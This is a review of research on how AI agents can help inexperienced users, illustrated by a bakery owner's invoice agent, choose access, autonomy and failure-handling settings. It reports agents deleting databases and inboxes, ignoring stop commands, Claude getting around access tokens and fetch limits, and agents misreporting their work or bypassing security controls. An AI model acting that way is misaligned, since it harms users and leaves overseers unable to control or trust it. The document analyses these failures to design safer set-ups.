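# How AI agents can help inexperienced users make the unstated choices in setting up a delegated task

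## What a user leaves unsaid when handing a task to an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions in software or accounts, whereas an ordinary chatbot only answers. It may search a mailbox, fill in a form, move files or make a payment. Definitions vary. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system that perceives its environment, reasons with some autonomy and acts toward goals its user has specified. Autonomy means what the agent may do without asking first, and it can range from checking with the user at every step to reporting only when the whole task is complete.

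Every agent has a set-up, which is all the choices about what it can reach, what it may do alone and what it does when something goes wrong, whether or not anyone made those choices deliberately. The same model can fail in different ways under different set-ups. Wang and colleagues studied 695 incidents from two public databases and found that what people could see, stop or undo when an agent failed depended on its set-up as well as on the model. Incident reports seldom describe the set-up in detail, so the study is better evidence that the set-up matters than of how much.

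Inexperienced users may know the task itself better than anyone, but they cannot foresee what a setting will allow the way technically trained people often can. An AI system can help by finding the choices they have left open, asking about the few that matter, and settling the rest.

### What delegation hands over

The most general account of delegation to AI is *Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind. In their account, a person who delegates does more than split a job into parts. They also transfer authority to act and responsibility for the work, which raises the question of who is accountable for the outcome. The researchers describe a range from "atomic execution", in which the agent follows a strict specification for a narrow task, to open-ended delegation, in which the agent may break up the objective and choose its own sub-goals.

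How much freedom an agent should have depends on the task. Tomašev and colleagues list eleven task characteristics, three of which matter most for everyday work. Reversibility is the degree to which someone can undo the effects, which is lower for sending an email than for drafting one. Verifiability is how easily someone can check the result. Contextuality is how much background, some of it sensitive, the agent needs to do the job well. They want the delegator to set the agent's role, boundaries and exact level of autonomy when assigning the task. Their framework is a proposal, and much of it is about markets in which agents hire other agents. It also assumes the delegator can write a specification with resource limits and a reporting schedule.

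Most people delegate a task to an AI agent by writing a sentence. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) point out that this also gives the agent considerable discretion over how to do the work. The agent interprets the request, plans the steps, picks the actions and decides what to report back. Mittal and colleagues call this discretion unavoidable, because a short instruction in ordinary language cannot specify all of these choices. They trace a range of failures to it, from overstepping authority to using up resources without progress.

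People care about the agent's discretion separately from the result. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science undergraduates complete five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and can read files, browse the web and send messages. The students trusted the agent least (3.10 out of 5) when it wrote and sent an email to a professor, and this was also the task on which they most wanted to be asked first (4.65). Checking which file to submit for a grade had higher stakes but did not provoke the same reaction. Some students regretted an action they would not have authorised even though they rated its output a success. The sample was small and at ease with technology, and the documents were mock-ups, so the figures may not carry over to other users. Pochampally and colleagues describe the user's "program"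 as the policy that fixes which actions the agent may take and under what conditions. A one-sentence request leaves most of that policy unspecified.

An agent's principal is the person it acts for and whose wishes it should follow. The term is familiar from economics, where the "principal-agent problem" arises when the person doing the work has different motives from the person who ordered it. The problem here can arise without that conflict, because an agent may be trying to do exactly what its principal wants without knowing what that is. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values the AI company Anthropic intends for its Claude models, Askell and Carlsmith count both the business that builds a product and the person using it as principals. They distinguish these from third parties, whose interests matter but whose instructions do not carry the same weight. Below, "principal"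 means the user.

### The bakery's invoices

The owner of a small bakery tells an assistant, "Set up something that deals with the supplier invoices in my email." She knows her suppliers, what flour ought to cost and who tends to deliver short. She has never configured an agent. If the assistant simply starts work, all of the following will have an answer:

- whether the agent can read only messages from suppliers or the whole mailbox, including letters from the bank and sick notes from staff;
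- whether it may pay an invoice or only prepare the payment, and up to what amount;
- whether it may delete or move a message once it has dealt with it;
- whether it may reply to suppliers in her name;
- what it does with a doubtful invoice, such as a duplicate, a sudden price rise or a request to pay into a new bank account;
- what it does when it needs an answer and she is busy at the ovens;
- how long it keeps running, and how much it may spend on its own operation.

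She has settled every one of these by handing over the task, in the sense that she has accepted, unseen, whatever happens in each case. Often the result is set by a default, which applies when nobody chooses. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) compares email assistants and notes that the stock email trigger in OpenClaw summarises new mail and never replies. An owner who installs it that way has a policy on automatic replies without ever being asked about them. Running costs can stay hidden for longer. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), which draws on accounts from OpenClaw users, identifies spending that people could see only after the fact as a recurring theme.

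AI developers have begun to write down what an agent and its user should agree on. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, requires a shared "scope of autonomy" that covers which sub-goals the assistant may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must pause. The product's design can fix that scope in advance, or the assistant can negotiate it. In one example, similar to the bakery case, a user asks for help clearing out old promotional emails and unwanted newsletters. The approved response is to show a list before unsubscribing and to archive the messages the user asked to delete. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the spec.

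*AM-Bench* (2026) tests how agents handle underspecified requests, which leave out information needed to choose the right action. It recommends that users state which data the agent may open, which operations it may perform, which changes need approval and when to stop searching. It also recommends separating permission to read a report from permission to open the records behind it. The advice is sensible, though untested, but it suits people who already know that these are separate permissions, and an owner who could write such a list would need little help with the set-up.

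Leaving the gaps to the agent is risky too. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) reports experiments in which agents with incomplete instructions for running software systems tended to act, almost regardless of how much damage a mistake could do.

### Three reasons for silence

A user can leave a choice unstated because she knows the answer but did not say it (an unsaid answer), because she has a preference but does not know the choice exists (an unseen choice), or because she has no preference yet (an unformed preference).

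Suppose the owner has for years paid the dairy only after checking the delivery note, and it did not occur to her to mention this. Her rule is an unsaid answer. Askell and Carlsmith use the term "background desiderata" for standards like this, which a user might leave out even when asked to spell out her goals. A language model cannot rely on its training to supply them. *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (2026) explains that needs nobody wrote down are unlikely to appear in the text models learn from. But the owner knows the answer, so the agent can usually get it by asking a plain question such as "Do you check anything before you pay?" The agent can also propose a guess for her to correct. If she can recognise the right way to handle an invoice but not describe it, a few old invoices with her comments may work better than a question or a guess.

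When a user doesn't know that a choice exists, someone has to explain it before asking her to make it. The owner would object at once to software reading her staff's sick notes, but she does not know that connecting "email" can mean connecting all of it. Asking whether she has any other requirements will not bring this up, and asking her to select a permission scope will confuse her. Someone has to tell her that the agent would be able to read everything, and that she could give it narrower access. Zheng, Tan and Lin (2026), in *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users*, put lack of risk awareness first among the barriers to a safe configuration, ahead of not knowing the remedy and not being able to carry it out. They argue this from earlier work on security software and do not measure it. More experienced users have this difficulty too. *Let the Agent Do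 It?* (2026) found through interviews and a survey that software practitioners often understand agents mainly through what they can see. A permission that the agent has not yet used is therefore easy to miss.

When a user has not yet formed a preference, neither a question nor an explanation is enough. An owner who has never had anyone to delegate purchasing to may have no view on whether the agent should query a 4% rise in the price of butter or let it through. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied this condition in writing and drawing tasks, using a language model to simulate a user whose wishes became specific only as the assistant brought up relevant options. When the researchers instructed one model, Llama, to help users discover what they wanted, its score for uncovering those wishes in the drawing task fell from 45.6% to 40.0%, because it mostly asked questions the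 simulated users could not answer. Another model, Qwen, offered concrete options under the same instruction, and its score in creative writing rose from 35.2% to 39.0%.

The simulation partly guarantees this result, since its users cannot express a preference that has not yet come up. Stronger evidence comes from a study with 75 human participants, in which people who worked with a model trained with the method were more satisfied and finished sooner. Unlike a draft, however, a payment can't simply be discarded. The closest equivalent for the bakery would be to show the owner what the agent would have done with each of last month's invoices, or to start with a cautious setting and revisit it after a few real cases.

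Researchers disagree about how often people lack a preference, and most of the evidence comes from health care. *Design of, and enrollment in, the palliative care communication research initiative* states that people facing a decision for the first time often start with uninformed preferences that shift as they learn more. But *Impact of discussion on preferences elicited in a group setting* reports that only a minority of people seemed to develop their preferences about states of health during questioning. The owner is new to delegation, but she already has views on money and suppliers, so it would be a mistake to treat her as undecided about everything.

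The closest published scheme is in *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026), a review of 198 interactive AI systems. It separates details the user has in mind but has not conveyed from details on which the user has not yet formed a view, and finds that systems use different remedies for each. A third category covers details on which any reasonable choice will do. The name of the owner's folder for paid invoices is one, and the system can fill it in and let her change it. But this category includes anything a user left open "whether deliberately or without considering it", so it does not separate choices the user does not care about from choices the user has not noticed. That may do little harm in the creative tasks reviewed, but it matters a great deal when setting up a delegated task, and the review excluded tools for configuration and operational control. The owner's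 request mentions neither the folder name nor the sick notes, so nothing in it shows that only the folder name is safe to fill in without telling her.

### Who does the helping

The agent itself may help with the set-up. OpenClaw's start-up file guides the user through naming the agent, giving it a personality and recording some basic facts about the user, but none of this limits what the agent may do. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that OpenClaw agents could seldom configure themselves reliably. When talking to an agent didn't fix a problem, the researchers had separate coding agents work directly on its machine, usually with more success. Zheng and colleagues built an OpenClaw add-on that audits the set-up and guides a non-technical user through the repairs.

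The agent that will do the work is well placed to identify which tools it needs, but it would be drafting its own limits, and any misunderstanding of the task would carry over into them. A separate helper can check those limits independently if it gets enough information about the bakery to work out what the job requires.

### Three bodies of research to draw on

Requirements elicitation, a part of software engineering, is the work of finding out what people need from a system before anyone builds it. Interviews are among its oldest and most common methods. *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation* (2025) describes how a fixed list of questions can shut out new ideas, while a free conversation can miss important topics. Analysts also watch people work. For *Knowns and Unknowns* (2023), Sporsem, Hatling and colleagues spent more than 80 hours with ship surveyors. They sort knowledge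 by whether the user has it and whether the developer has it. An "unknown known" is something the user knows but the developer doesn't. An assistant setting up the bakery's agent is in the developer's position, because it is familiar with the software but not with the bakery's trade.

Research on clarifying questions starts from a request the user has already made and studies how a system can choose a good question to obtain information the request left out. *IntentRL* (2026), a project on research assistants, takes a typical approach. It instructs the model to find the most critical missing piece of information and ask one concise question with two or three possible answers. Kim and colleagues object that much of this work assumes users already know what they want and have merely not said it.

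Preference elicitation, long used in economics and health research, draws out what people value, often by having them choose between concrete alternatives. In a discrete-choice survey, for instance, respondents choose between options that differ in a few features, and the analyst infers from many such choices how much each feature matters to them, so nobody has to state a general rule. *Preferences as fairness judgments* describes the dispute over whether people have stable preferences for such a survey to measure, and the same doubt applies to any attempt to infer an owner's policy on late payments from a handful of her answers.

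A system that helps the bakery owner can use all of this in sequence. First, it finds the choices her request leaves open, which requires some idea of what every set-up contains. It then decides which ones to ask her about, chiefly by how much her answer would improve what the agent does, and whether to raise each one before the work starts or when a case comes up. It words the questions so that she can answer them without being steered, and settles the remaining choices with defaults or predictions. Last, it turns the results into limits that the software enforces and that she can change later. If she says that no money should go to a new bank account without her approval, the payment tool itself has to block such a transfer until she approves it.

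## The choices about access, autonomy and failure in every set-up

The choices in a set-up fall into three groups: access (what the agent can reach), autonomy (what it may do alone) and failure handling (what it does when something goes wrong). A choice in one group can settle a choice in another. For example, an agent that cannot reach the bank needs no payment limit. If an agent can only prepare payments, the owner still has time to catch a mistake.

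### Access

An agent connected to an email account may be able to read some or all of the messages, as well as label, move, delete, draft and send them. The bakery's agent needs to read messages from suppliers, open the attached invoices and save copies in one folder. The owner's request doesn't require it to delete anything.

If nobody separates these permissions, the agent gets all the access the connection provides, which may have little to do with the connection's purpose. Wang and colleagues describe a coding agent that used an access token meant for managing web domains. The token also allowed destructive changes to live systems, and the agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. An agent can also inherit access from a person. Amazon's Kiro agent had an engineer's elevated permissions while fixing a bug, which let it bypass a rule that two people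 must approve such changes. It put a cloud service in mainland China out of action for roughly 13 hours. The bakery owner's agent could likewise inherit access to her bank account, which she never granted, if it works in a browser where she is already signed in to her bank.

Read-only access is safer than permission to make changes, but it is still risky. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) points out that once an agent has read an email it should not have opened, no protocol can undo that. The only effective way to protect the staff's sick notes is to give the agent no access to them from the start.

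The owner must also decide where information may go. An agent that can read widely and write to anyone can leak whatever it has read. In one incident collected by Wang and colleagues, an agent that reconciled accounts for a financial firm exported 45,000 customer records in response to a request phrased as routine administration. A stranger could likewise write to the bakery asking for copies of its recent bank statements "to settle a query on your account". If the agent may write only to suppliers on a list the owner has checked, and may attach only the invoice under discussion, it can't send the stranger those statements.

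Access also needs an end date, or it can outlast the reason for granting it. Wang and colleagues found 44 incidents in which permissions or decisions handed over for one purpose had spread to other activities. Withdrawing access may not remove data that has already been stored. Microsoft's Copilot kept returning stored content from more than 20,000 code repositories after they were made private or deleted. If the owner tries the agent for three months and then disconnects it, she should know what happens to the invoices and bank details it has saved.

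### Autonomy

A standing rule can allow a kind of action, require the agent to ask first, or forbid it. The bakery's agent might file invoices without asking, ask before paying one, and never change a supplier's bank details.

Without such a rule, the agent has to infer from the wording of the request how far to go. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood, and it bought a dozen, charging about $31 to his card, even though "find" is a fairly clear verb. The owner's request for something that "deals with" her invoices is vaguer and could mean anything from sorting them to paying them.

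A spending limit of $300 per payment still allows the agent to pay five invoices of $290 in one afternoon, so the owner also needs a limit on the total for a day or week, and probably a list of permitted payees. Even a payment within all these limits can be wrong, such as $280 for flour that never arrived. Bhatia and Neuman separate two questions that designers often treat as one, whether a payment stays within the rules and whether the user wanted it. Software can answer the first definitively but can only estimate the second, because nobody can observe what the user had in mind.

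They propose that systems report the rule check and the estimate separately, and that the agent should need more confidence before taking an action that is harder to reverse. But they also raise a serious objection, which is that developers would have to know how often the estimates were right to set the confidence threshold, and user feedback reflects what people tolerate more than what they originally meant.

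The owner may not realise that her agent can pass work to other agents. It might start a helper agent to read scanned invoices, or deal with a supplier's billing agent. She can forbid this, allow it only for certain jobs, or require that any helper gets less access than her agent has. If nobody sets a limit, a helper that only reads scans may also be able to send email. Bhatia and Neuman argue that one company's agent can pass limits such as a maximum payment to another's, but cannot pass on its judgement of what the user wants. A confidence score alone would leave out the conversation it was based on, and sending the conversation too would expose private information. This is a reason for the bakery owner to let her agent exchange invoices with a supplier's agent, but not to let it rely on that agent's claim that she has agreed to a price.

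People rarely mention limits of this kind when they describe how an agent should do a job. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. Each considered one scenario from each of nine areas of life, including travel, communication and personal finance. If they wanted the AI to do at least a little of the task, they then described how it should do it. They asked for help or collaboration in 66.2% of the usable answers, for the AI to act or produce the result itself in 48.0%, and for both in some. They specified the form of the result or of the interaction in 34.4%, and explicitly kept the right to review, choose, approve or override in only 8.8%.

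Wheeler and colleagues conclude that participants often favoured "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work while people keep some involvement or the final say. The 8.8% would be weak support for this on its own. But the question was about how the AI should perform the task and did not mention approval, so the figure is better evidence of how seldom people bring up approval than of how few care about it. When Pochampally and colleagues asked students about it directly, the students strongly wanted a say before an agent emailed their professor.

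### Failure handling

An agent that runs into trouble can try again, try another way, ask for help or stop. Trying again is harmless when downloading an attachment, but not when moving money. Suppose the bank's website freezes just after the agent confirms a transfer to the dairy. The agent can't tell whether the payment went through, and a second attempt may pay the dairy twice. Restarting the agent from a saved point doesn't remove this risk. Bhatia and Neuman cite research in which a restarted agent composed a slightly different request the second time, which could keep a bank from recognising it as a repeat. A better rule for the bakery is for the agent to check the account for the first payment before trying again, and to ask the owner if it still can't tell whether the payment went through.

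Retries and total running costs also need limits. In a post collected by Mittal and colleagues, a user of the coding tool Cursor described an agent that apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times. The bakery's agent could spend a night retrying one unreadable scan, at the owner's expense. A spending limit would cap the bill whatever the cause, but somebody also has to decide what happens when the agent reaches it. If the agent stops after paying an invoice but before recording the payment, the next run may pay that invoice again, so it should have enough budget in reserve to finish the invoice it is working on.

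Whether the owner can undo a mistake depends mostly on decisions made before it happens. Google's Antigravity coding agent, asked to clear one project's stored files, deleted an entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. The bakery's agent can archive messages instead of deleting them, and schedule payments for the next morning so that the owner has an evening to cancel. Bhatia and Neuman recommend the saga, a method from database research that pairs each step of a job with a remedy prepared in advance. The remedy for a scheduled transfer is to cancel it, while the remedy for an email already sent is at best a correction.

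They would attach the remedy to the permission, so that any agent that receives the permission also receives the means to undo its effects. They suspect that easy undoing would tempt developers to let agents guess more often, though nobody has measured this. Some effects also fall on people outside the arrangement. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that removed another member from a waiting list while trying out a booking system and could not restore the person's place.

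When something goes wrong, someone needs to know, perhaps the owner or her bookkeeper, and a technical log would be of little use to either. Bhatia and Neuman suggest a short summary of what the agent completed, what it undid, what is still pending and what nobody can reverse. They add that the literature tends to assume the user is available to read it, though she may be asleep or offline.

The set-up also needs a rule for what the agent does when the owner doesn't reply. The agent can wait, take a cautious step agreed in advance, contact someone else or go ahead. Waiting is fine for a query about the price of butter but can lead to a late fee when an invoice is due at midnight. The owner could have the agent hold price queries until she has time and send anything due within a day to her bookkeeper. If she makes no choice, the product's design determines whether the agent treats her silence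 as refusal or consent.

She also needs a way to stop the agent from wherever she is likely to be. In one of Wang and colleagues' cases, a director of AI alignment at Meta watched an OpenClaw agent begin deleting her Gmail inbox. Her repeated commands from her phone did not stop it, and it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails by the time she reached her computer and ended the process. A bakery owner with her hands in dough and her computer in the back office would have the same problem.

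### When the agent is blocked

A supplier's website may refuse the agent's login, or a file may require a permission the agent lacks. The agent can then stop or look for another route. Looking for another route is useful if the obstacle is accidental but harmful if someone put it there on purpose, and the agent may not be able to tell which.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) gives examples of Claude looking for another route when it should have stopped. In some cases Claude reached data that an organisation had put behind an access token or a fee. In others it got around limits on the tool it used to fetch web pages. It also submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found so far had minimal real-world impact. The examples do not show how often Claude stops when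 it should, but they do show that a developer cannot assume it will. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company has cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

A practical rule is that the bakery's agent may work around a problem only by using access the owner has already granted for that purpose. It could ask the supplier to email a copy of the invoice, but it could not search the owner's old messages for a password to the supplier's website, even though it is able to read them. Banning all workarounds would make the agent nearly useless, since it would give up whenever a link was broken.

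But stopping a task can also harm the user. Bhatia and Neuman imagine a user who asks an assistant to secure a rented flat. The assistant pays a holding deposit, which the user loses if the application is not completed. The letting agency's own agent then demands the user's full bank history and biometric identification, far more than the user agreed to share. A security monitor detects the violation and ends the job. This protects the user's data, but the user loses the deposit and receives only an error message.

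A deposit may be at risk whoever handles the application, but Bhatia and Neuman argue that a person facing the same demand could negotiate, complain to someone senior, or decide that the flat was worth the loss of privacy. The monitor allows none of these options. They want the system to explain the trade-off before it halts, so that the user chooses which loss to accept.

This is a position paper with an invented case. Its remedy is weak if the excessive demand comes from a fraudster, who would want to reach a user with only minutes to save a deposit. It seems safer to keep the refusal in place and give the user time and another way forward. Suppose an email asks the bakery's agent to pay the flour supplier into a new account. The agent should hold the payment and tell the owner the same day, because if she doesn't know, the bill goes unpaid and Saturday's flour may not arrive. It should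 also give her the supplier's phone number from her own records, not the one in the email.

### What users report going wrong

Mittal and colleagues, at Microsoft and Georgia Tech, provide the broadest evidence on how these choices go wrong in practice. They collected 163,487 posts written in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026, and looked for cases in which an agent carried out a task in a way its user did not expect. They excluded service outages and failures due only to lack of ability. They drew up initial categories by reading 120 posts, then used a language model to search larger samples for missing categories, which added six. The final taxonomy, MANDATE, has 23 categories in seven groups. A model then applied it to the whole collection and found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts.

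| Group | Share of instances | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resource failure | 29.0% | Running on without progress (15.4%), using too many resources (9.1%), stopping too early (4.5%) |
| Adherence failure | 26.8% | Ignoring an instruction (13.0%), departing from the expected course (11.5%), making an unexpected plan (1.8%), failing to adapt to changes (0.5%) |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Misreporting its actions (10.3%), the state of its environment (3.2%), its tools (3.1%) or its references (0.8%) |
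| Autonomy boundary failure | 15.7% | Acting outside the task (7.5%), taking a consequential step without asking (4.2%), bypassing a security control (1.3%), asking needlessly (1.2%), leaving its role (0.8%), passing on work or permissions improperly (0.6%) |
| Social norm violation | 6.8% | Overconfidence (3.6%), giving in to the user against the evidence (1.4%), excessive flattery or apology (1.3%), judging its own work too kindly (0.5%) |
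| Exposure of information | 2.5% | A single category |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | A single category: appearing to succeed without meeting the user's real aim |

The largest group of failures concerns when an agent stops and what it uses up, although people tend to think of permissions when they want to limit an agent. Their share rose over the 18 months, while adherence failures fell from 31.43% to 20.65%. Mittal and colleagues suggest that as models became better at following instructions, people gave them longer tasks with more room for waste.

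Limits on time and cost apply directly to the first group, and rules about which actions need approval apply to much of the autonomy group. But permissions cannot stop an agent from reporting a payment it never made. To catch a false report, the owner needs evidence from another source, such as confirmation from the bank.

The shares don't measure how often each failure happens. People choose what to post, and dramatic failures make better stories. Most of the activity was in communities about coding, and complaints about termination and resources were most common in two communities whose members often run models on their own equipment. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, the model's labels were nearly always right, but it had missed about a third of the failures.

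### What users notice and remember

In July and August 2026, Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 people who delegated tasks to agents very often. Almost half worked in software engineering, so the group was far more experienced than the bakery owner. Each participant read a short scenario for each of five categories, said whether they had experienced that kind of failure, and rated how serious it was and how easy it was to notice. Between 14 and 17 people rated each category.

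Eleven of 17 survey respondents had experienced an agent running on without progress, five of 17 had seen one bypass a security control, and one of 14 had had information exposed. The categories ranked by the share of respondents who had experienced them were in almost unrelated order to their ranking on Reddit (a correlation of 0.03, where 1 would mean identical order). The survey's ranking is rough because each category had so few respondents, but the mismatch is a good reason not to use the Reddit shares to decide which settings matter most.

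Participants expected more serious failures to be harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61 between severity and noticeability across the 23 categories. They rated three failures as both severe and hard to catch: bypassing a security control, taking consequential steps without asking, and passing on work improperly. Bypassing a security control had the highest severity score, at 4.24 out of 5, while needless questions scored only 1.93. Participants were judging written scenarios, so these ratings don't measure what people catch in practice. The low count for exposed information may also be misleading, since people who didn't know their agent had leaked data wouldn't report it. If the worst failures are hard to see, the owner cannot rely on watching the agent and correcting it later, and needs to settle the choices that govern those failures before the agent starts.

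Participants who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious than those who had only imagined it, and were more willing to delegate again. They also tended to propose changing their instructions or checking the work by hand, whereas those who had only imagined the failure were more likely to propose changing the agent's permissions. Changing instructions or checking by hand may be quicker to do, but checking takes up time that the agent was supposed to save, and an instruction that software doesn't enforce works only if the agent follows it.

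Before seeing any scenarios, participants had described a time when an agent failed to meet their expectations. Only 36 of the 73 gave a specific account of a delegation failure, and these accounts covered 14 of the 23 categories. After reading the scenarios, at least one person recognised each of the 23 from experience. The gap was widest for excessive flattery or apology, which 13 of its 16 raters had encountered but nobody had mentioned unprompted. The initial question asked for only one instance, so it could not have captured everything each person remembered. Even so, how often a failure came up unprompted was unrelated to how many people had experienced it.

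If people who use agents all the time need a concrete example to think of a failure, an owner who has never used one is unlikely to mention retries or inherited logins when asked "What could go wrong?" She can recognise a specific problem, such as the bank's website freezing halfway through paying the dairy, and has probably had it herself.

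## How an agent finds the choices a request leaves open

The bakery owner's request states only the job and where to find the invoices, so the agent has to notice for itself that everything else is missing. It can interview her, compare her request with a list of what a set-up contains, measure how unsure it is of her meaning, or try the job on sample invoices and see where the results differ.

Researchers have tested all four methods, but mostly on choices about the content of a task, such as which file to use or what a website should show. The results are only indirect evidence of how well the methods work for choices about permissions and failure handling.

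### Interviewing the user

Some of what the agent needs is tacit knowledge, which people use without putting it into words, such as the owner's habit of checking the delivery note before she pays the dairy. Ambiguity in an interview can be a clue to such knowledge. *LLMREI* (Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang, 2025) summarises four kinds that Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi distinguish: general ambiguity, multiple understandings, incorrect disambiguation and correct disambiguation. Suppose the owner says, "I pay the regulars straight away." If the agent notices that "regulars" could mean weekly suppliers or suppliers she has known for years, it can ask which she means, and her answer may reveal a rule she has never stated. If it settles on the wrong meaning, neither of them finds out until a payment goes wrong.

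Asking for a walk-through instead of a list of requirements also helps. "Take me through the last invoice you paid, starting from the email" is more likely to bring up the delivery note than "What are your rules for paying?" Korn and colleagues built this technique into one version of LLMREI, a chatbot that interviews people about software they want. But in one interview, the interviewee wasn't sure how a customer would make a booking and asked for help, so the bot wrote the walk-through itself. An owner who accepts an agent's account of how she handles invoices may only be approving its guess.

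Korn and colleagues tested LLMREI, an interviewing chatbot running on GPT-4o, in 33 interviews. The interviewees, mostly computer science students, played clients who wanted software for a hair salon or a group of ski resorts. With a three-sentence prompt, the bot fully drew out 60.94% of the requirements on the researchers' list and partly drew out another 12.76%. With a much longer prompt containing detailed interview guidelines, it did no better and never uncovered two of the salon's eight requirements. The interviewees had just read a description of the business, so the study tested whether the bot asked about the right things but could not test whether people can express what they know only from habit.

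In one interview, LLMREI did ask whether different staff roles needed different levels of access. The interviewee replied that resort managers should have full access to their own resort's systems, while other staff should see only their department and the stock held elsewhere. It is encouraging that an ordinary interview reached a choice about access and got a usable answer. But the question was about what employees could do in the finished software, not what the bot itself was allowed to do. In another interview, the bot asked for the user's email address to arrange a follow-up meeting, which Korn and colleagues raise as a privacy concern.

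A larger test gave poorer results. *REQELICITGYM* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) has 101 scenarios in which a client gives a short description of a website and withholds about six further requirements on average. A language model plays the client and reveals a requirement only when the interviewer asks about it. Seven models current in early 2026 acted as interviewers, asking one question at a time for up to 20 turns. The best, DeepSeek V3.2, uncovered 32% of the hidden requirements, and Claude Opus 4.5 uncovered 8%. Asking more questions did not guarantee success. GPT-5.2 used nearly all its turns and uncovered 13%.

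The models differed much less in which requirements they missed. DeepSeek uncovered nearly half of the requirements about how people would use the site or what it would contain, but about 1% of those about visual style, and no other model did better on style. When the researchers let the models reason before each question, the models asked useful questions earlier in the interview, but coverage did not reliably improve. DeepSeek's coverage fell to 19%, and its interviews became about half as long.

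Real clients often volunteer information, but the simulated client never does, which makes the task harder. The task is also easier in simulation because the client has a complete list of its requirements and can state any of them on request, whereas the bakery owner has no such list for an agent's permissions. In a check against 33 real interviews, the simulated client agreed fairly well with people on when to disclose information (0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but those interviews were also about software features.

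### Working from a checklist

If a model never asks about visual style, a developer can add style to a list of things it should ask about. The same research group did this with OntoAgent, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe in *From Chat to Interview*. OntoAgent uses a tree with three levels. Experts supply the top level, which for websites consists of interaction, content and style. A language model then reads sample website descriptions and adds topics such as search at the second level and details such as sorting rules at the third, with a question for each detail.

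When a client describes a new website, OntoAgent ranks the branches of the tree by how relevant they seem. It asks about the most promising detail and ranks the remaining ones again after each answer. If the client rejects a topic, OntoAgent drops all the details under it. After several fruitless questions under one top-level heading, it asks whether the client has any other needs of that kind and removes the whole branch if the client says no.

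On the same 101 scenarios, the methods uncovered these shares of the hidden requirements:

| Method | All | Interaction | Content | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal prompt | 13% | 19% | 13% | under 1% |
| LLMREI, short prompt | 39% | 59% | 51% | 9% |
| Prompt based on common interviewer mistakes | 52% | 70% | 65% | 17% |
| OntoAgent | 69% | 74% | 64% | 55% |

OntoAgent's lead over the next best method comes almost entirely from style requirements. The lead is partly built in, because experts gave OntoAgent the same three headings that the test uses to sort requirements. The sample descriptions also came from the same collection as the test scenarios, though from a separate part of it. Still, the built-in headings are the useful part for the bakery, because an agent with "failure handling" at the top of its tree is much more likely to ask what it should do when the bank's website freezes.

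A checklist misses any choice that nobody put on it. OntoAgent's method of shortening the interview would also be risky for permissions. A client who says she has no other needs for the look of her website probably knows what she wants, but if the bakery owner says the same about access, she may just not have noticed the choice. The agent should drop a branch about permissions only when the choice cannot arise, for example because the agent has no connection to the bank, or when the owner has seen the specific choice and answered it.

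A list of candidate choices can also be too long. When Jin and colleagues built the tree from 15 sample descriptions of each type of website instead of five, coverage rose from 69% to 73%. With 20 samples, the useful questions started to come later because the agent had more candidates to choose from.

People who work from a list face a similar trade-off between breadth and depth. Singhal, Carvalho and Breaux (2026), in *AI-assisted Script Management for Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, gave 21 untrained interviewers an AI-written script and a display of which topics they had covered. The tool counted a topic as covered only if it could cite a passage in the transcript. These interviewers got through 86% of their scripted questions, while 22 trained interviewers who had written their own scripts got through 69%. But the untrained interviewers covered fewer topics, 9.6 on average against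 14.5, and asked roughly three times as many follow-up questions on each. The study cannot separate the effect of the tool from that of training.

The tool also built its scripts from the topics each interviewer knew best and discarded unfamiliar ones. That may keep an interview about video streaming relevant, but a set-up helper that discarded whatever the bakery owner found unfamiliar would leave out the choices she most needs to hear about.

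The agent can also compare what the owner says with a description of her software. Sivakumar, Lochner and colleagues (2026) tried this in *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations*, using transcripts of twelve interviews at eSentire, a cybersecurity company. Their system, LENS, uses a language model to extract the wishes people stated, then infers unstated ones from their complaints, their working habits and a list of the company's tools. Two of the company's experts rated 104 inferred requirements and on average expected 75% of them to save time. The experts agreed with each other only moderately, and nobody counted the unstated requirements LENS missed.

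LENS looks for work to automate, which makes it a poor starting point for finding limits. Even when it was supposed to extract only stated wishes, about a quarter of its output was wrong at its best setting. Its most common error was treating a mention of manual work as a request to automate it. If the owner says she checks every delivery note by hand, an agent that makes this error might take over the check she relies on to catch short deliveries.

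### Measuring the model's uncertainty

An agent can also look for gaps by estimating how sure it is. It may be unsure how to do the job or unsure what the user wants, and only the user can settle the second. A single confidence score doesn't distinguish between them, so Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, has the model score each separately at every step.

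Before choosing an action, the model rates how incomplete the request is. A score of 0 means the request allows only one correct interpretation, 0.5 means the user probably has an unstated preference, and 1 means critical details are missing. The model then picks an action and separately rates its confidence in that action. If the incompleteness score is 0.5 or more, the agent must ask for clarification instead of acting.

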